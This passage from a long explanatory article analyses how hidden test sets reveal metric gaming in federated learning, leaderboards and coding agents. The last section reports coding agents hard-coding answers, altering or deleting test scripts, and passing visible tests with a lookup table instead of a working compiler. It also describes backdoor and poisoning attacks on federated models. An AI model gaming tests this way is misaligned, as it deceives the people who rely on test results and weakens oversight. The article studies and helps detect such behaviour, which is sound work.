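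The models probably lost accuracy because the new images were slightly harder, not because of adaptive overfitting. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, since they had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test images. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and on the other dataset, CIFAR-10, the best models lost less than the others.

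The Kaggle competitions that Roelofs and colleagues studied also showed little overfitting. That is encouraging, but the private score decides who wins, so contestants have a good reason not to chase the public one. Clients rewarded on the public score have the opposite incentive.

Researchers have suggested several reasons why reuse does so little harm:

- Good models tend to make the same mistakes, so 1,000 submissions contain far fewer than 1,000 independent attempts.
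- Researchers often act on a score only if it clearly beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt point out that anyone who does this is in effect following the Ladder rule.
- Many datasets have more than two classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the worst possible bias is smaller with more classes. For m classes it falls roughly with √m, until another term of order k/n becomes the larger one.

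ImageNet's 1,000 classes should therefore make it much harder to overfit than a test for melanoma, which has only two possible answers.

### Choosing the best of many private attempts

A participant can also benefit from chance by testing many models and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Its operator let companies test unreleased models and then publish a score for only one of them. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.)

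To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also ran simulations but reported inconsistent results, giving a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points from ten in another.

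LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test as many models as capacity allowed, that the gap between the identical copies' scores was within the margin of error, and that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between models. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes raises the best score by only about 11 points, and that new votes after the release gradually remove this gain. In an earlier reply, it had stressed that the site publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected that this didn't address companies' ability to choose which model to release.

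The estimates can be reconciled by accounting for the number of votes per model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a gain of 45 points from choosing the best of 27 versions, using data with a median of 163 votes per model. It also reports a median of 3,464 votes for new models on the live site. Chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so the gain on the live site would be about 45 × √(163/3,464), or ten points, which is close to LMArena's figure.

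But new votes correct only the part of the gain that comes from luck. If a company tests 27 models that really differ, it will tend to pick the one voters like best, and that model will keep its lead. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, and it is one if voters' preferences are a good measure of welfare. If they aren't, private testing gives companies an efficient way to raise the metric without raising welfare.

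Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many private models each company can test at once, for example to three. For companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned instead to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

Outsiders usually can't tell how many versions of a model a company tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden attempts it would take before a published lead might be due to chance. The answer depends on how similar the versions are. In the paper's examples, 27 related versions offer as many chances of a lucky score as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. On another leaderboard, 391 of the 394 leads examined between one model and the next were too small to be convincing even if nobody had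 tested hidden versions.

### The server's own choices

Luck can inflate the top score on a hidden test too, even if nobody outside sees any results. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect by repeatedly redrawing a benchmark's tasks at random and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the leading score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points.

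A federated server would make the same mistake if it compared ten rules for combining updates and reported the hidden score of the best one. Suppose all ten produce models with a true tail accuracy of 88%, and the server has 1,270 tail images. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 1.4 points too high on average. If the scores have a correlation of 0.75, which is more realistic for models trained on the same data, the average excess falls to about 0.7 points.

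The hidden test split becomes a validation set if the server uses its score to decide when to stop training, which version of the model to keep or how to set the learning rate. Dwork and colleagues list stopping rules and tuning among the common ways researchers reuse test data, often without thinking of it as reuse. The server therefore needs a separate validation set for these choices.

### Leaks without a published score

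A penalty can reveal as much as a score. If the server fines clients whenever tail accuracy falls below 0.88, they learn after each round whether the model fell below that threshold, and the random-submission attack can work with only that kind of signal. A rule change can also reveal a result, since hospitals that suddenly earn more for melanomas will guess that the model has been missing them.

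Rare penalties reveal less about the hidden examples than frequent ones. Over 40 rounds there are about a trillion possible patterns of penalty and no penalty, but only 10,701 with three penalties or fewer. With 5,000 hidden examples and no signals to clients, the final model's score is within 1.9 points of its true accuracy at 95% confidence. The margin grows to 3.6 points if the rules allowed at most three penalties, and to 5.6 points if any pattern was possible. These are worst-case margins, but they are a reason to penalise only large and lasting falls in the score.

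Tests of commercial language models leak more directly, because the questions usually have to go to the vendor's servers. Singh and colleagues note that a company running its own model receives every question that Chatbot Arena users put to it. When they tested three models instead of one, they collected 19.4% of the site's questions, up from 5.9%. They also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live site.

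An evaluator can avoid leaking test questions to the vendor by running the model on its own computers. If the vendor won't allow that, the evaluator should assume each question is secret only until its first use. A federated server already has a copy of the shared model, so it can test the model without sending its test images elsewhere.

None of these methods protects against insiders. A doctor who helped label the hidden melanomas might also work for a client hospital and could pass the images on. Letting very few people see the examples can reduce the risk, as can having a program do the scoring and return only totals.

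### Budgets, rotation and retirement

An evaluator should decide before the first round how many exact scores it will release. The random-submission formula gives a cautious budget:

| Hidden examples | Scores that allow a gain of one point | Scores that allow a gain of two points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,270 | 1 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 79 |

These limits are probably too strict for researchers with no money at stake, given how little overfitting there was on ImageNet and Kaggle. They make more sense when rewards depend on the score and participants can submit whatever they like. The budget should cover every signal that reaches participants, including penalties. The server should separately count how often it uses the split for its own choices.

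Dividing a fixed stock of examples among the rounds doesn't avoid the limit. If a server split 5,000 examples into 40 portions and used each once, each round would have only 125 examples. At 90% accuracy, the standard error would be 2.7 points, about the same as the 2.8 points an attacker could gain from 40 scores on the full set. Participants couldn't exploit this noise, but a modest fall in accuracy would be hard to detect. Rotation therefore needs a steady supply of new examples.

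New examples can be harder or easier than the old ones even if the evaluator collects them the same way, as the ImageNet study found. Each time the server replaces part of the split, it should score one unchanged model on both the old and the new examples. Otherwise it might attribute a drop in scores to the clients when the new pictures caused it. New pictures of the same classes also won't hide which classes the server tests, the leak that concerned Truong and colleagues.

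To find out whether the split has leaked, the server can leave a random part of it unused from the start, then score the current model on both parts after, say, a year. If each part has 1,000 examples and accuracy is near 90%, a score more than about 2.6 points higher on the regularly used part would be good evidence of a leak or overfitting.

The server should retire its current examples when the budget runs out or someone outside has seen them. It can add retired examples to the public validation split, where honest participants can learn from them and check the labels for mistakes.

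## Telling gaming from other causes of a gap

The public score can be far above the hidden one even if every client is honest. Kim and colleagues trained a federated model on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, with digits as the head classes and letters as the tail. With no gaming or attacks, the model recognised 75% of the digits but only 51% of the letters, a metric-welfare gap of 0.244. Letters are probably harder because there are more of them, and some look like each other or like a digit.

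The nine gaming clients in the Fashion-MNIST experiment produced a gap of only 0.110, so a rule that treated any gap above 0.2 as gaming would miss them and flag the honest federation.

### The change in the gap

An operator with an honest baseline can subtract its gap from the observed one:

change in gap = (M − W) observed − (M − W) baseline.

For Fashion-MNIST this gives 0.110 − (−0.030) = 0.140. The subtraction removes any difference in difficulty that was already there in the baseline.

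The change in the gap also equals the change in M minus the change in W, so the gap can widen for different reasons. Kim and colleagues attacked the FEMNIST model in two ways, each using 30% of the clients. In the poisoning attack these clients sent harmful updates, and in the backdoor attack they taught the model to respond to a secret trigger. As a defence, the server used either FedCC, which filters out clients whose models differ too much from the others', or Attack-Adaptive Aggregation, which changes how much weight each client gets. The table compares each attack with a run that had the same defence and no attack.

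| Defence and attack | Change in M | Change in W | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedCC, poisoning | −0.093 | −0.185 | +0.092 |
| FedCC, backdoor | −0.063 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Attack-Adaptive, poisoning | +0.150 | +0.121 | +0.029 |
| Attack-Adaptive, backdoor | +0.057 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

The gap widened every time, but none of these results fits the definition of metric gaming. M and W both fell with FedCC, and both rose with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation. The amount the gap widened is again a poor measure of harm. The backdoor attack under FedCC lowered welfare by almost eight points but widened the gap by only 1.5 points. The poisoning attack under Attack-Adaptive Aggregation widened the gap more, even though welfare rose by 12 points.

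An operator should therefore compare each of M and W with the baseline. If M has risen and W has fallen, some clients may be gaming the metric. If both have fallen, an attack or a technical fault is more likely. If both have risen, the model has improved, even if the gap is wider.

### Where a baseline can come from

Kim and colleagues suggest several ways to approximate an aligned run, each with its own weakness:

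| Baseline | What the operator compares | What else might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox run | The live system and a simulated honest federation | The clients' data |
| Earlier rounds | Scores now and scores before the suspected gaming | The stage of training, the clients and the population |
| Rule change | Scores before and after a change in rewards or audits | Which clients take part |

In a sandbox, the operator controls every client, so it can run one version with honest clients and others in which 10% or 30% drop the tail. Comparing them would show what gaming looks like for this task. But the server doesn't have the hospitals' images, so the operator has to use public ones or its own. If the melanomas in those images are easier to recognise than the hospitals', the honest gap in the sandbox will be too small, and the live system will look suspicious even if its clients are honest.

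Earlier rounds involve the real clients and their data, but they make a fair baseline only if the scores had already levelled off. If a few clients were already gaming by then, the comparison will understate the damage. Kim and colleagues treat estimates from past incidents as rough lower bounds.

A rule change tests the cause more directly. Changing the payments can change how much clients game, but it doesn't make a blurry photograph easier to classify. If the server audits clients more strictly and M then falls a little while W rises a lot, some clients were probably gaming before. But a rule change can also drive clients away. In the stylised simulation, the share of clients taking part fell from 67% to 60% as the public weight went from 1 to 0.2. If the clients that leave hold most of the melanomas, W could fall even though the remaining clients have stopped gaming. The operator could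 later reverse the change and see whether the scores return to their earlier levels.

### Noise and the wrong reference

Kim and colleagues tested whether noise that protects privacy makes gaming more harmful. Each client shortened its update if it exceeded a set length, then added random noise before sending it. The researchers ran an honest federation and one with 30% gaming clients at three noise levels:

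| Noise level | W, aligned | W, gaming | Loss at the same noise level | PoG against a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8831 | 0.8289 | 0.0542 | 0.0545 |
| 0.05 | 0.8802 | 0.8290 | 0.0513 | 0.0544 |
| 0.10 | 0.8440 | 0.7807 | 0.0633 | 0.1095 |

The PoG in the last column doubles, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that even moderate noise can make gaming more harmful. But they compare every gaming run with an honest run that had no noise. At the highest noise level, the honest federation's tail accuracy was 0.039 lower than without noise. By this method, that federation would have a PoG of about 0.04 even though nobody in it was gaming.

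Comparing runs with the same noise gives a much smaller effect. The loss rises from 0.0542 to 0.0633, or from 6.1% to 7.5% of the aligned welfare. If tail accuracy varies between identical runs by about 0.006, as estimated earlier, the difference between two losses has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so the increase of 0.009 could easily be chance. At the middle noise level, the loss was slightly smaller than without noise.

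The published PoG figures also don't match their stated reference, the noise-free aligned welfare of 0.8831. Dividing by that value gives 0.061, 0.061 and 0.116, while the published figures imply a reference of about 0.877. The doubling appears with either reference, so the mismatch doesn't explain it.

Kim and colleagues suggest that noise makes gaming worse by weakening the signals the operator relies on. That may be true in a working federation, but these runs don't test it, because the gaming clients had a fixed strategy and the test as described had no audits or penalties for the noise to weaken.

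The change in the gap would have misled an operator here too. Between noise levels of 0 and 0.05, the widening caused by gaming grew from 0.093 to 0.120, although the loss of welfare didn't grow. Most of the increase came from the aligned run, where noise lowered M by more than two points. An operator who turned on privacy protection and used earlier scores as a baseline could similarly blame the clients for damage done by the noise.

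### A negative Price of Gaming

A poor reference can also make an attack look beneficial. With Attack-Adaptive Aggregation, the poisoning attack had a PoG of −0.315, as if it had raised welfare by almost a third. The reference was the run with the same defence and no attack, in which the model recognised only 38% of the letters. With FedCC and no attack it recognised 51%, so using Attack-Adaptive Aggregation instead apparently lowered welfare by a quarter.

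If the FedCC run is the reference instead, the PoG of the poisoning attack becomes 0.013, and that of the backdoor attack changes from −0.099 to 0.176. These figures don't isolate the effect of the attacks either, because the defence is different too. Kim and colleagues mention that a reference can be poor because the defence suppresses useful updates from honest clients, which could well have happened here. When there are no attackers, a method that gives less weight to suspicious updates may reduce the weight of updates from clients with unusual handwriting.

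It is harder to see why adding attackers would help. Perhaps the defence flagged them instead of honest clients, or the difference may be due to chance. The server picked only 12 of the 32 clients in each round, and the paper gives one figure for each condition, with no measure of how much repeated runs varied. Several more runs without an attack would show whether 38% was typical.

### Rival causes and how to check them

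Even with a good baseline, a rise in M and a fall in W can have other causes than gaming:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Score the model on fresh examples | The fall in W disappears |
| Harder test examples | Score an old, unchanged model on old and new examples | The old model does worse on the new ones |
| A shift in the population | Collect new examples by the old procedure and score the old model on them | The old model still does worse |
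| Changed participation | Compare rounds with and without particular clients | W fell when certain clients left |
| Honest clients with little tail data | Inspect the clients' records | They never had many tail examples |

A single fall in W can be due to chance, so it should be large compared with its standard error before anyone acts on it. An operator who checks every month or tests several classes at once needs a stricter threshold. Kim and colleagues recommend watching for sustained trends instead of reacting to a single round.

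A gap can also arise because the new examples are harder or the population has changed. In a hypothetical case, tail accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70 after the server replaces its hidden images. Last year's model, which the server kept, scored 0.80 on the old images and scores 0.74 on the new ones. The new images therefore account for about six of the ten points, and the clients' behaviour could account for at most the other four.

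The six-point gap could have arisen because the server's staff happened to pick difficult cases, in which case patients are no worse off. It could also have arisen because family doctors have bought new cameras that the model handles badly. That would reduce patients' welfare, but retraining the model on newer photographs would help more than investigating the hospitals.

A gap may also arise because clients' data differed from the target population from the start. Xie, Su and Mi (2026) point out in *Beyond Non-IID* that people who opt in to training may come from a narrow group, while the finished model has to serve a broader one. This kind of gap would appear in the first rounds and could persist even if every client trained honestly.

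**Changed participation.** If a specialist skin clinic leaves the consortium, the average contains fewer melanomas, so M rises and W falls, as they would if a hospital had started gaming. Attendance records would show that the change began when the clinic left, and inviting it back for a few rounds would show whether W recovers. Departures and gaming can also occur together. In the stylised simulation, 95% of clients took part when all were honest, and 64% took part when some were gaming.

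**Honest clients with little tail data** are the hardest explanation to rule out. The gaming clients that discarded their tail pictures then trained normally on the rest, and an honest client that never had any would send the same kind of update. No test of the model or its updates can therefore distinguish a hospital that deleted its melanoma pictures from one that never had any. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues created such honest clients by giving some clients only classes that the evaluator didn't care about.

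A hidden tail score measures a loss of welfare. It contains no information about which client caused the loss or whether anyone intended it.

Automatic detectors can easily mistake unusual data for misconduct. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a detector that scores each client's model on synthetic data and flags the client if the model's error is above the median. If the median is taken over all the clients, about half of them will be above it even when everyone is honest. That may be acceptable if the only goal is to keep harmful updates out of the model, but it would be a very poor basis for a penalty. The paper reports that the detector did better than existing ones, including in tests where each client had data from only three classes.

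### The same comparison in schools

Education researchers have compared scores on a test that has consequences with scores on one that doesn't. In Texas in the 1990s, students had to pass a state test to graduate, and the scores affected evaluations of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on this test with gains on a national test that had no such consequences. From 1994 to 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the students' ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on the national one. Klein and colleagues suspected that schools were drilling students in the state test's types of question, though they said they didn't know the cause. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objected that students would naturally improve more on a test that matched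 their state's curriculum. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) examined the individual questions and found that differences in skills and format explained the extra gains for fourth graders but not for eighth graders.

Participation and chance can also affect the school comparison. Klein and colleagues note that Texas was excluding more students with disabilities from the national test and that more students were dropping out or repeating a year, all of which could raise average scores without anyone learning more. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared state and national trends from 2009 to 2024 and found that state scores rose faster, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. But the national trends had a reliability of only 0.45, so more than half of the variation in them was error. A difference in one state over two years is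 therefore weak evidence of inflated scores, while a consistent difference across many states is much stronger evidence.

### Re-scoring the model without one client

If the server can see each client's update, it can estimate how much that client affects the tail:

1. Combine all the updates and score the model on the hidden tail examples.
2. Combine them again without client i and score the result.
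3. Subtract the score without client i from the score with everyone.

Researchers call the result a leave-one-out score:

LOO(i) = W(all clients) − W(all clients except i).

A negative score means the model does better on the tail without the client. Xie and colleagues calculate these scores on a small set of examples from the target population and use them to decide which clients to include in training. In their image experiments, this gave higher accuracy than other ways of choosing clients. They found that a client's contribution varied considerably from round to round, so one bad score isn't much evidence against a client.

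Single clients can be hard to detect in this way. The nine gaming clients in the Fashion-MNIST experiment together lowered tail accuracy by 3.6 points, or 0.4 points each if they shared the damage equally. If removing one client changes whether the model is right on 1% of 1,270 hidden pictures, the standard error of the difference is about 0.28 points, so the server would often miss an effect of 0.4 points. Removing a client's latest update also leaves the effects of its earlier ones in the model, so the measured effect would probably be smaller still. If the server tests 30 honest clients at the 5% level, it should also expect one or two false alarms.

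Leave-one-out scores also ignore how clients' contributions overlap, as *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) points out. In an invented example, hospitals A and B have similar collections of melanomas, while C has none:

| Updates included | Tail accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.80 |
| C alone | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.70 |
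| All three | 0.70 |

Hospital C gets a leave-one-out score of −0.10, which is reasonable. But A and B each get zero because either can replace the other, even though together they supplied everything the model learned about melanomas.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this. It is the average change in accuracy when a given hospital joins, taken over every order in which the hospitals could join one at a time. Hospital A adds 0.40 if it joins before B and nothing if it joins afterwards, so its value is 0.20. B's value is also 0.20, and C's is −0.10. The three values add up to 0.30, the whole improvement from 0.40 to 0.70. Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires scoring a model for every possible group of hospitals. With 30 hospitals, that is more than a billion models, while leave-one-out scoring needs only 31, so in practice researchers approximate the Shapley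 value.

Some methods score clients without test data. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes one that gives clients more credit if their updates consistently point in the same direction as the average update. This could badly misjudge clients that hold rare data. If most hospitals have few melanomas, the hospital with the most will send an unusual update and may get the lowest score.

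Scoring clients on the hidden tail avoids that problem but measures only what they contribute to the tail. According to *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026), contribution scores become less reliable if the server's validation data differ from the clients'. A hidden tail split is designed to differ from the clients' data, so a hospital with thousands of excellent mole photographs and no melanomas could get a negative score without having done anything wrong.

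### When the server can't see the updates

Many federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server add up the clients' updates without seeing any of them separately. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) explains how this obstructs attribution. The server has only the old model and the new one, so it can't subtract one client's update. Each client can subtract its own, but then it has to report its own score truthfully, and it needs the test data to calculate that score. If the server shared its hidden tail examples for this purpose, they would no longer be hidden.

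Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose a score called Everybody-Else, which doesn't require clients to grade themselves. Each client measures how much the rest of the group contributes without it. The server then calculates hospital A's score from the other hospitals' measurements, since each of those includes A's contribution. A can't directly raise its own score, but all the hospitals still need the test data. The method also assumes that clients train honestly and cheat only when reporting scores, so it doesn't cover the kind of gaming that Kim and colleagues studied.

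A server may be able to learn something about individual clients anyway. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, ranked participants by data quality and used the results to detect misbehaviour. According to Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, this works only if a random selection of clients takes part in each round. If tail accuracy tends to fall in rounds that include a certain hospital, that is a reason to examine the hospital more closely. The method wouldn't have worked in the Fashion-MNIST experiment, where all 30 clients took part in every round, but a server could leave out a few clients each round to create the necessary variation. The hospitals might object, since they may have asked for secure aggregation to keep the server from drawing conclusions about any one of them.

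### Auditing some of the clients

Audits can estimate the damage without an update from each client. Kim and colleagues simulated six patterns of gaming and measured welfare as the average accuracy on tail examples held by all the clients. They repeatedly drew a random share of the clients, estimated the PoG from those clients alone, and compared the estimate with the true figure. They counted an estimate above 0.05 as an alarm.

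| Clients audited | Rank correlation with the true order | Standard deviation of the estimated PoG | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.771 | 0.0222 | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.943 | 0.0106 | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.771 | 0.0060 | 1 of 6 | 0 |

The rank correlation is 1 if the audit puts the six patterns in the right order of harm. It seems odd that auditing half the clients should do worse than auditing a quarter, but with only six patterns the figure is very coarse. The formula is

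ρ = 1 − Σd²/35,

where d is the number of places by which each pattern is out of position. Swapping two neighbours gives 0.943, and swapping two patterns that are two places apart gives 0.771. The apparent advantage of the 25% audit is therefore probably an accident.

The standard deviation is more useful because it can be used to estimate how often an audit will raise a false alarm. If the true PoG is 0.03 and the errors follow a normal distribution, an audit of 10% of the clients will wrongly put it above the 0.05 threshold about 18% of the time. An audit of 25% will do so about 3% of the time, and an audit of 50% will almost never do so. According to Kim and colleagues, the remaining false alarms involved patterns whose true PoG was close to the threshold, where even a small error can change the result.

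The simulated clients reported truthfully, but a real hospital could show an auditor only its most obvious melanomas. The estimate also covers the federation as a whole, so it doesn't show which clients are gaming. An auditor would have to compare the examples a client holds with the ones it used in training to find that out.

### A decision procedure

An operator who sees W fall can work through the possible causes roughly in order of cost:

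1. Check that the fall is too large to be chance, if possible on fresh examples.
2. Score an old, unchanged model on the old and new examples. If it drops by as much as the current model, look for a change in the test or the population.
3. Check whether the privacy noise, the method of combining updates or the list of participants has changed.
4. Compare M and W separately with the best available baseline. If both have fallen, look for an attack or a fault. If M has risen and W has fallen, some clients may be neglecting the tail.
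5. Re-score the model without each client over many rounds, if the server can see the updates, and use the results only to decide whom to audit first.
6. Find out whether those clients had tail examples and left them out. If they never had any, look for other sources of tail data.

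## What hidden tests catch and miss in coding agents and language models

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises code with little human help. Agents can produce more code than anyone has time to read, so developers often rely on automated tests to check whether it works. An agent that can see the tests can write code that passes them and does little else, which AI researchers call reward hacking. The public metric, M, is the share of visible tests a program passes, and the share of hidden tests it passes is an estimate of welfare, W.

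Unlike the federated server, the evaluator receives the agent's whole program, so it can read the code after a suspicious score to see what the agent did.

### Two sets of tests for one program

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines, for a parser for a common data format, to about 110,000, for an operating system kernel. The agent received a written specification, outline code and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The researchers then scored its program on held-out tests that combined the features.

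For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might require all three in one query. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out tests, and the reference solution passes all of them. The researchers call M minus W the reward hacking gap.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of 43 to 48 points. Models with better scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some. (Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the sizes may be out of date.)

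The gap also tended to grow with the length of the task. It never exceeded 21 points when the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points when the solution had more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, though length was only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21).

Giving agents more rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. Zhao and colleagues had found something similar in earlier work on speeding up code for graphics chips, where M was the speed of a piece of code by itself and W was the speed of training a whole model with it. The share of tasks with a public improvement was 26 percentage points higher than the share with a real one after ten steps, and 58 points higher after 100.

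### Gaming or unfinished work

An honest programmer who hadn't finished the job would have a positive gap too, but Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. They reason that the held-out tests add no requirements to the specification, so a fully compliant program would pass both sets. Suppose an unfinished program's features all work alone, and any two work together 90% of the time. A query with three features has three pairs, so it works about 73% of the time if the failures are independent. A query with five features has ten pairs and works about 35% of the time. Larger programs have more features to combine, so the gap could grow with program length even without gaming.

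Four of the programs in the paper show how different the causes can be:

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compiler" that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Earlier, genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database whose features don't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

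A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. In the first row, the agent wrote 2,900 lines that recognised the visible test programs and returned their expected outputs. Compared with the genuine compiler from the same run, M rose by 44 points and W fell by 43, which fits the definition of metric gaming. The Price of Gaming is 1 because no welfare was left. The agent worked inside a search program that kept whichever draft had the best visible score, so it discarded a partly working compiler in favour of a useless one.

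The database is a weaker case. It raised both scores compared with the outline code the agent started from, and the researchers don't consider it deliberate hacking. They read a selection of programs and found few deliberate exploits, but many more programs in which features didn't work together or the agent had missed edge cases.

They also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could make the features work together but previously had no reason to. That task has only 11 held-out tests, though, so the improvement is about three tests. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Those tasks may have been too hard for the agents.

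Other experiments suggest reading moderate gaps cautiously. *hacktrace* (2026) lists 20 training runs of a code-writing model. Eight ended with the model passing the visible tests at least 90% of the time but all the tests less than 7% of the time, a gap that is hard to explain innocently. But some runs that the paper labels honest had gaps of up to 25 points.

What an agent writes as it works can help distinguish the two. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 runs in which two AI judges had both found reward hacking. In 59% of them, the agent had named the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. Those agents knew at least some of what was wrong, while a program that misses an edge case may contain no sign that the agent noticed a problem.

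Claude's C Compiler had a different weakness. It often failed to reject invalid programs. Its developers had tested it on a standard collection of more than 900 valid programs, and it passed them all. Zhao and colleagues gave it 299 held-out tests, including 61 invalid programs, which account for nearly all of its roughly 50 failures. The gap of 14.5 points probably understates the weakness, because 150 of the held-out tests came from the standard collection. If the compiler passed all 150 again, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

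### Errors in both directions

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), first released in November 2025, compared hidden tests with other ways of detecting reward hacking. It used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest questions. Each agent got a folder with the problem, a file for its solution, the visible tests and the script that ran them, and could edit all of these files. The researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agent.

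They ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine problems were ambiguous, for example because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. The table shows the results for the other 145, as counts calculated from the published percentages. A heuristic solution here is one that works on many inputs but doesn't solve the general problem.

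| What the agent did | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made an honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Hard-coded answers or altered the tests | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Used a heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 25 |

(The table omits five correct Gemini solutions where the agent deleted the test script after finishing.)

Passing only the visible tests was a poor sign of gaming, since four of the nine solutions in the middle column were honest. Three used a correct method that was too slow, and the fourth missed an edge case. Each failed only one hidden test, so a rule that required two failures would have cleared all four, though it might also have cleared some of the hacks.

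Hidden tests also missed some cases. Three heuristic solutions by Claude passed every test because the problem's tests covered the possible inputs poorly. With so few hidden tests, a flawed program can pass even if the coverage is good. A program that is right on 95% of inputs has a 60% chance of passing ten random tests, but less than a 1% chance of passing 100. The one hack in the first column did not affect the score because Gemini's solution was correct even though it had altered the test script.

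Most of the misconduct is in the last column, where agents took shortcuts and still failed. Anyone measuring how often agents cheat has to count these cases, even though their low visible scores are enough to keep the bad code out.

Agents hard-coded answers much more often on the nine ambiguous problems. Five of those hard-coded solutions passed only the visible tests, and three also passed the hidden tests. Across all 154 problems and three agents, 14 of 462 solutions (3%) passed only the visible tests, and ten of those 14 involved hard-coding or heuristics.

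Gabor and colleagues also had language models read and judge the code. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no known hack. On the ambiguous ones, it made two errors of each kind. The researchers concluded that hidden tests added little to such judges, and used only the GPT-5 judge when they tested ten more models.

That comparison could have overlooked hacks that every method missed, because the researchers reviewed 27 solutions, nearly all of which a judge or another automatic check had flagged, and spot-checked only some of the rest. This makes "no known misses" weaker evidence. Contest solutions are also short, and judges may do worse on large programs. The researchers suggest using hidden tests as a first filter in large studies because they cost less to run and persuasive text in the code can't change their results.

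### New questions for an old test

A company can also overfit a model to a benchmark, perhaps unintentionally, because models train on text from across the internet, which may include the benchmark's questions. To measure this, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 questions in the style of GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems. They kept GSM1k private, as described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

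The comparison is informative because the two sets appear to be about equally hard. People asked to pick out the one new question among five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old questions or 4.36 new ones, so the new ones may have been slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

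Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on the new questions. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k questions word for word tended to have larger drops, as you would expect if they had memorised the questions, but this tendency accounted for only about a third of the variation between models. Even the overfitted models could do some of the maths. Phi-2's score, for example, fell by 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems.

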